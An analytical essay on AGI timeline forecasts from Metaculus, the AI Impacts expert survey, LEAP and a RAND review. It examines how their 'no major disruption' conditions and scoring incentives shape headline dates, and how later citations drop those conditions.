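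The simplest reply to the incentive problem is that forecasters are mostly honest. Many take part because they enjoy it or want the published number to be useful, and neither motive depends on collecting points after a war. Nobody forecasts on a question that closes in 2199 mainly for the points awarded then. If people were careless about points they would never benefit from, they would be careless about every distant date, with or without a catastrophe.

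### Do forecasters allow for ruined futures?

Metaculus's extinction forecasts are some evidence that its users don't just maximise their points. On the question about extinction within five years of AGI, the community forecast was 2% in October 2025, with 142 forecasters, and 1% a year later, with 168. Both forecasts are low, but a user who enters anything above the minimum gains no points by doing so and scores slightly worse if humanity survives.

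Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) is an even more extreme case. It is about when the last human would die, so no one could ever collect points for a correct answer. Forecasters therefore had nothing to gain by answering honestly, or by answering at all, but 66 people had still made forecasts, with a median of March 2046.

Metaculus's 1% is harder to interpret, because forecasters may have given a lower figure than they believed. The tournament's superforecasters, who could earn rewards without waiting to see whether humanity survived, gave the same median for extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. This suggests that the incentive problem isn't keeping Metaculus's figure far below what careful forecasters believe. But the match could be a coincidence, because the two questions cover different periods and superforecasters may be more sceptical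 of extinction than Metaculus users are.

Forecasters on question 5121 also seem to have wars and bans in mind. Users can vote on factors that would affect the date, and in the version that Longterm Wiki recorded, a Chinese war over Taiwan (84 votes) and strong American regulation (52) had the most votes of the factors shown. The page marked both, along with a collapse in AI funding, as making AGI "earlier", and a demonstration of better AI reasoning as making it "later", so the labels are probably reversed. The votes show that dozens of people considered war and regulation important, but not how much delay they allowed for.

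The probability beyond the end of the range is more informative about permanent derailments. In an older version of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the community put 2.3% of its probability after 2199 when its median was November 2031. By February 2025 that share had fallen to 1.7%. These are shares of the community's combined probability, not the percentage of forecasters who expected AGI after 2199 or never.

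Some of this 1.7% presumably reflects doubts about the technology. Some may come from the interface, since Metaculus users build their forecasts out of bell-shaped curves whose tails can extend past the last date. If all of it came from permanent derailments, their hazard rate in the constant-hazard model would be about 0.24% a year, given a median about five years away. That is twice the catastrophe rate that the tournament's superforecasters expected, so Metaculus's forecast is compatible with their rate but not with the 15% in the invented world.

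Annulling the question in those futures would have moved the median date earlier by only a month or two. In February 2025, the cumulative probability rose from 25% in October 2026 to 50% in April 2030, and annulment would have meant rescaling the remaining 98.3% of the forecast to 100%.

The effect would be larger if forecasters had left out derailments that they privately expected. Suppose they believed that an early, permanent derailment would prevent AGI in 10% of futures, but ignored those futures because nobody would be scored in them. An honest unconditional forecast would have reached 50% around January 2032, where the published curve reached about 56%. The incentive problem would have made the published median nearly two years too early. Nothing in the published forecast rules this out, because a forecaster who ignores ruined futures enters the same numbers as one who doesn't expect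 any.

In October 2026, the newest median forecast put general AI about four years away, which leaves even less time for a derailment to come first. A 1% yearly risk of permanent derailment adds little more than a month to a four-year median, compared with five years to a 24-year median. Even the 4.9% yearly risk from all five of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's derailments would add only about seven months to the four-year median. These calculations assume a constant risk, but a sudden ban in response to alarming AI systems could have a much larger effect.

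Grace and colleagues compared Metaculus's median of 2031 with their own survey's HLMI date of 2047. Under Metaculus's rules, forecasters are supposed to allow for derailments, while the survey told respondents to assume no major disruption. That difference alone would make the survey's date earlier, but it is 16 years later, so the treatment of derailments can't explain the gap. If both forecasts treated derailments the same way, the gap would probably be wider.

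## What happens to the condition when the date is quoted?

Grace and colleagues state the condition in the abstract, where most readers will see it. In the preprint, they introduce the 2023 survey's dates for HLMI with "If science continues undisrupted", and they kept the phrase in the journal version 21 months later. The next sentence gives the FAOL dates without a condition. This is accurate, since only the HLMI question has the disruption clause, but a reader could easily assume that the condition applies to both sets of dates.

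The body of the paper is less consistent. The section on HLMI quotes the clause, but the caption of the main chart reports the 13-year drop without it, so anyone who copies the chart into a presentation leaves out the condition. On its results page, AI Impacts prints the whole question, including the clause, just above the result.

### Who keeps the condition

A handful of later uses show how writers drop the condition, but they are too few to show how often. Here, a writer counts as keeping the condition if it appears in the same passage as the date.

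Two articles kept the condition by quoting the original wording. *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances Of AI Causing Human Extinction*, on the popular website BroBible, quotes the abstract. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, quotes the passage containing the condition and comments that "every task" is a very high bar.

Paraphrases were worse at preserving the condition, including the survey team's own. In a blog post about the results, AI Impacts wrote that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by one to five decades, but left out the condition. That range combines a 13-year drop for HLMI, which was forecast under the condition, with a 48-year drop for FAOL, which was forecast without it.

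PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports a 50% chance that machines better and cheaper than humans at all tasks will be feasible by 2047. It keeps the word "feasible" but omits the assumption that science continues without major disruption.

The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) drops the condition and changes the event. It gives 2047 as the date by which AI has a 50% chance of outperforming humans on "all 39 tasks" in the survey. Nobody made that forecast, because the survey asked about each task separately. The 50% date for the hardest task was about 2050.

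*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a paper on a different survey of AI experts, cites the AI Impacts survey without the condition. It gives the median expert's answer as 2061, which is the outdated result from 2016. It also reports that 10% of experts answered 2026, apparently a misreading of a 10% probability as a tenth of the respondents.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND Corporation's 2026 review, gives the 2047 date in its summary and methods chapter, both times without the condition. Language models drafted most of the text, and each coauthor then checked every reference. The year is correct and the cited paper exists, so a reference check could miss the omitted condition. The review states its own assumption that current investment and improvement will largely persist, and lists things that could end them,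 including a credit squeeze and government intervention. It doesn't mention that the survey's respondents had made a similar assumption.

Portfolio's article on the 2024 survey gives the HLMI dates from all four rounds, and the 2098 date for occupations, without mentioning the "no major disruption" condition. It attributes the 56-year gap between tasks and occupations partly to definitions and to how the questions were asked. Readers who don't know about the condition can't consider it as another possible cause.

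Some specialists also overlook the condition. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticises careless question wording and cites ESPAI as an example. In the comments, Bouchard attributes the 69-year gap between the answers to two ESPAI questions essentially to replacing "tasks" with "occupations". The questions differ by much more than one word, and the "no major disruption" clause is one of the differences.

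Most readers of the January 2024 coverage may not have noticed the date, because the headlines were about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gives no date for HLMI, but it discusses another of the survey's assumptions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected, among other things, that some of them told respondents to assume HLMI would eventually exist. Researchers evidently notice assumptions that they suspect make the results more alarming. The disruption clause probably makes the date earlier, which some people would also find more alarming, but none of the critics in the article mention it.

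### Four dates side by side

Losing the condition does more damage when several forecasts appear together, because the reader naturally assumes that they answer the same question. These are recent headline dates from the main sources:

| Forecast | Event | What it assumes away | Is non-arrival possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI's HLMI question, 2042 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Major negative disruption to science | Barely. Respondents can express doubt, but every fitted curve climbs to 100% |
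| Metaculus's "general AI" question, November 2030 | Someone publicly describes a system that passes four tests, one of them physical | Nothing stated | Yes, but the forecast puts it together with arrival after 2199 |
| LEAP's experts, 2050 | Most panelists agree that AI can do nearly all non-physical work | Every future in which they don't agree before 2100 | Not in the date. A separate answer gives a 20% chance of no agreement by 2100 |
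| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo), about mid-2028 | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI | Every non-technical slowdown | Yes. Halstead's forecast leaves 20% for after January 2035 or never |

The dates span 22 years because the forecasts differ in the events they cover, the conditions they assume, and who made them and when. Writing software, for example, is a much smaller job than doing every task. The span therefore doesn't measure how much forecasters disagree about AI.

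Differences in definition and in condition can bias a comparison in opposite directions, as they do in the RAND review. Its summary correctly describes HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task, but its methods chapter attributes Müller and Bostrom's older definition to the survey, a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human. Researchers would presumably have given that easier milestone an earlier date than 2047, so the mistake makes them look more pessimistic about the technology than they are. Leaving out the "no major disruption" condition has the opposite effect, because they then seem to expect HLMI sooner than they do. The two errors may partly cancel out, but not reliably.

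The gap between LEAP's and ESPAI's dates is harder to explain. LEAP's milestone is easier because it leaves out physical work, yet its date is eight years later, so the definitions can't explain the gap. The conditions could explain some of it, since LEAP's date includes delays from wars and bans, while ESPAI's respondents set major disruptions of this kind aside. But LEAP's panelists also had to predict when their colleagues would agree, and they answered more than a year after ESPAI's respondents. No calculation from the published dates can separate these causes.

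The effect of a definition or a condition is easier to see when only one of them changes. Among LEAP's experts, removing the condition that AGI arrives before 2100 moves the date from 2050 to about 2057 or 2058. For Kokotajlo, changing the milestone from an Automated Coder to AGI while keeping the condition apparently moves the date by less than a year. So the condition can matter more than the definition, at least when the forecaster expects one milestone soon after the other.

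RAND compares ESPAI's date of 2047 with a Metaculus date of about 2033 and offers a sensible reason for the gap. A forecasting platform needs an event it can verify, so it defines the target more narrowly, which makes the target easier to reach. This explanation covers the difference in definitions but omits that the survey and the platform also treat a war differently.

### Does it matter?

Leaving out the condition does little harm when the reader wants to know how hard researchers think the technology is to build. Suppose a graduate student wants to know whether the field became more confident after ChatGPT. She compares the HLMI dates from the 2022 and 2023 surveys and finds that the 2023 date is 13 years earlier. Both surveys used the same clause, and she isn't asking about disruptions such as wars, so quoting the clause would hardly change what she learns.

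The omission matters more to someone planning for the date itself. For example, a health ministry may be deciding how many radiologists to train, and a student who starts in 2030 might work until about 2070. The ministry takes the 2042 date at face value and uses the constant-hazard model to estimate an 18% chance that HLMI still won't exist in 2070. If there is also a 1% yearly risk of a permanent ban on AI research, the chance is 30%, and the ministry is much more likely to need those radiologists than it had thought. An official who looked only at the headline date would think the omission trivial, because the median moves by only about two and a half years.

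Safety planning, for which Portfolio treats the HLMI date as a deadline, falls somewhere in between. Planning for an early date is cautious, since a planner who ignores disruptions will at worst finish too soon. She also can't count on being able to use every extra year that a disruption brings. A war that closed AI laboratories would probably stop much of their safety research too, whereas a ban on large training runs might let it continue. It is reasonable for her to use the conditional date as long as she knows that it assumes no major disruption.

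When a date is quoted without its "no major disruption" condition, readers who haven't seen the assumption can't allow for it. The question format alone moved the 2023 median by more than most plausible derailment risks would, but a large error from the format doesn't cancel an error from the condition. Respondents may also have skimmed past the clause, in which case a date without it describes what they were thinking quite well. Both points are better reasons to distrust the date than to leave out the condition.

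Omitting the condition also matters more for planners who prepare for disruption. RAND advises American officials to prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think one is unlikely. It gives the same officials an HLMI date from respondents who may have assumed that no such crisis would happen.

### Better ways to ask and report

Including the condition with the headline figure takes only a few words: "AI researchers give even odds of machines that can do every task by 2047, if nothing major disrupts science." The abstract's "undisrupted" is shorter, but it omits "major" and so suggests that respondents ignored small setbacks too. Charts need the condition in the caption because people copy them without the surrounding text.

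The Forecasting Research Institute set a precedent when it corrected its first LEAP report. The original wording gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance, although the panelists had predicted how many of them would choose that scenario, not how likely it was. Bouchard pointed out that someone 51% sure that 30% of the panel would choose a scenario and someone 99% sure of it would both answer "30%". Connacher Murphy, a coauthor of the report, had defended presenting the results as probabilities but agreed that the report should explain the wording. Within two weeks of Bouchard raising the point, the institute changed the sentence to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid", which is clumsier but matches the question.

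When the Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP's AGI dates in 2026, it still left the condition that AGI arrives at all out of the heading, which gave a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050". The condition appeared only in the paragraph below. An accurate heading would have been barely longer: "Experts give AGI an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it comes, a median date of 2050."

Before these examples appeared, a reader commenting on the forum copy of the AI Impacts post recommended that people quoting ESPAI use both HLMI and FAOL, give intervals instead of medians, and make clear that the forecasts come from a possibly biased group of experts. This is good advice, but it makes the condition more important. Anyone who quotes both milestones should mention that only one has the condition. An interval also includes late dates, which derailments affect far more than early ones.

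Survey designers could also ask separately how likely a disruption is. RAND recommends building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how a timeline changes under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. A simpler first step for ESPAI would be to ask HLMI respondents for the chance of a "major negative disruption" to science before HLMI exists, within 10, 20 and 40 years. If the question repeats the clause's wording, a respondent who counts a long ban as a disruption would leave it out of her HLMI date and include it in her disruption estimate, so her two answers would be consistent even if other people read the phrase differently. ESPAI could also include a question about how long respondents expect such a disruption to delay HLMI.

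The extra questions about disruption could go to only some respondents, so the survey wouldn't get longer for everyone else. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked a subset of 671 respondents about other researchers' views, including how much they disagreed with the typical researcher about when HLMI would exist. A group of that size could answer the disruption questions.

The writer of an AGI question on a forecasting platform can include a rule that specifies whether the date is conditional on no catastrophe. For an unconditional date, the rule could be: "If a war, disaster or ban delays AI, this question stays open. If no qualifying system exists by the closing date, for whatever reason, the answer is later than that date." A conditional date needs a trigger that people can check, such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's threshold of more than 10% of humanity dead within five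 years. With that threshold, forecasters would still have to account for bans and most wars, so the question's title should mention catastrophes rather than disruption in general.

For Metaculus's existing AGI questions, it would be enough to add a note confirming that they stay open after a catastrophe. People who quote dates from these questions could then add that the dates allow for delays.
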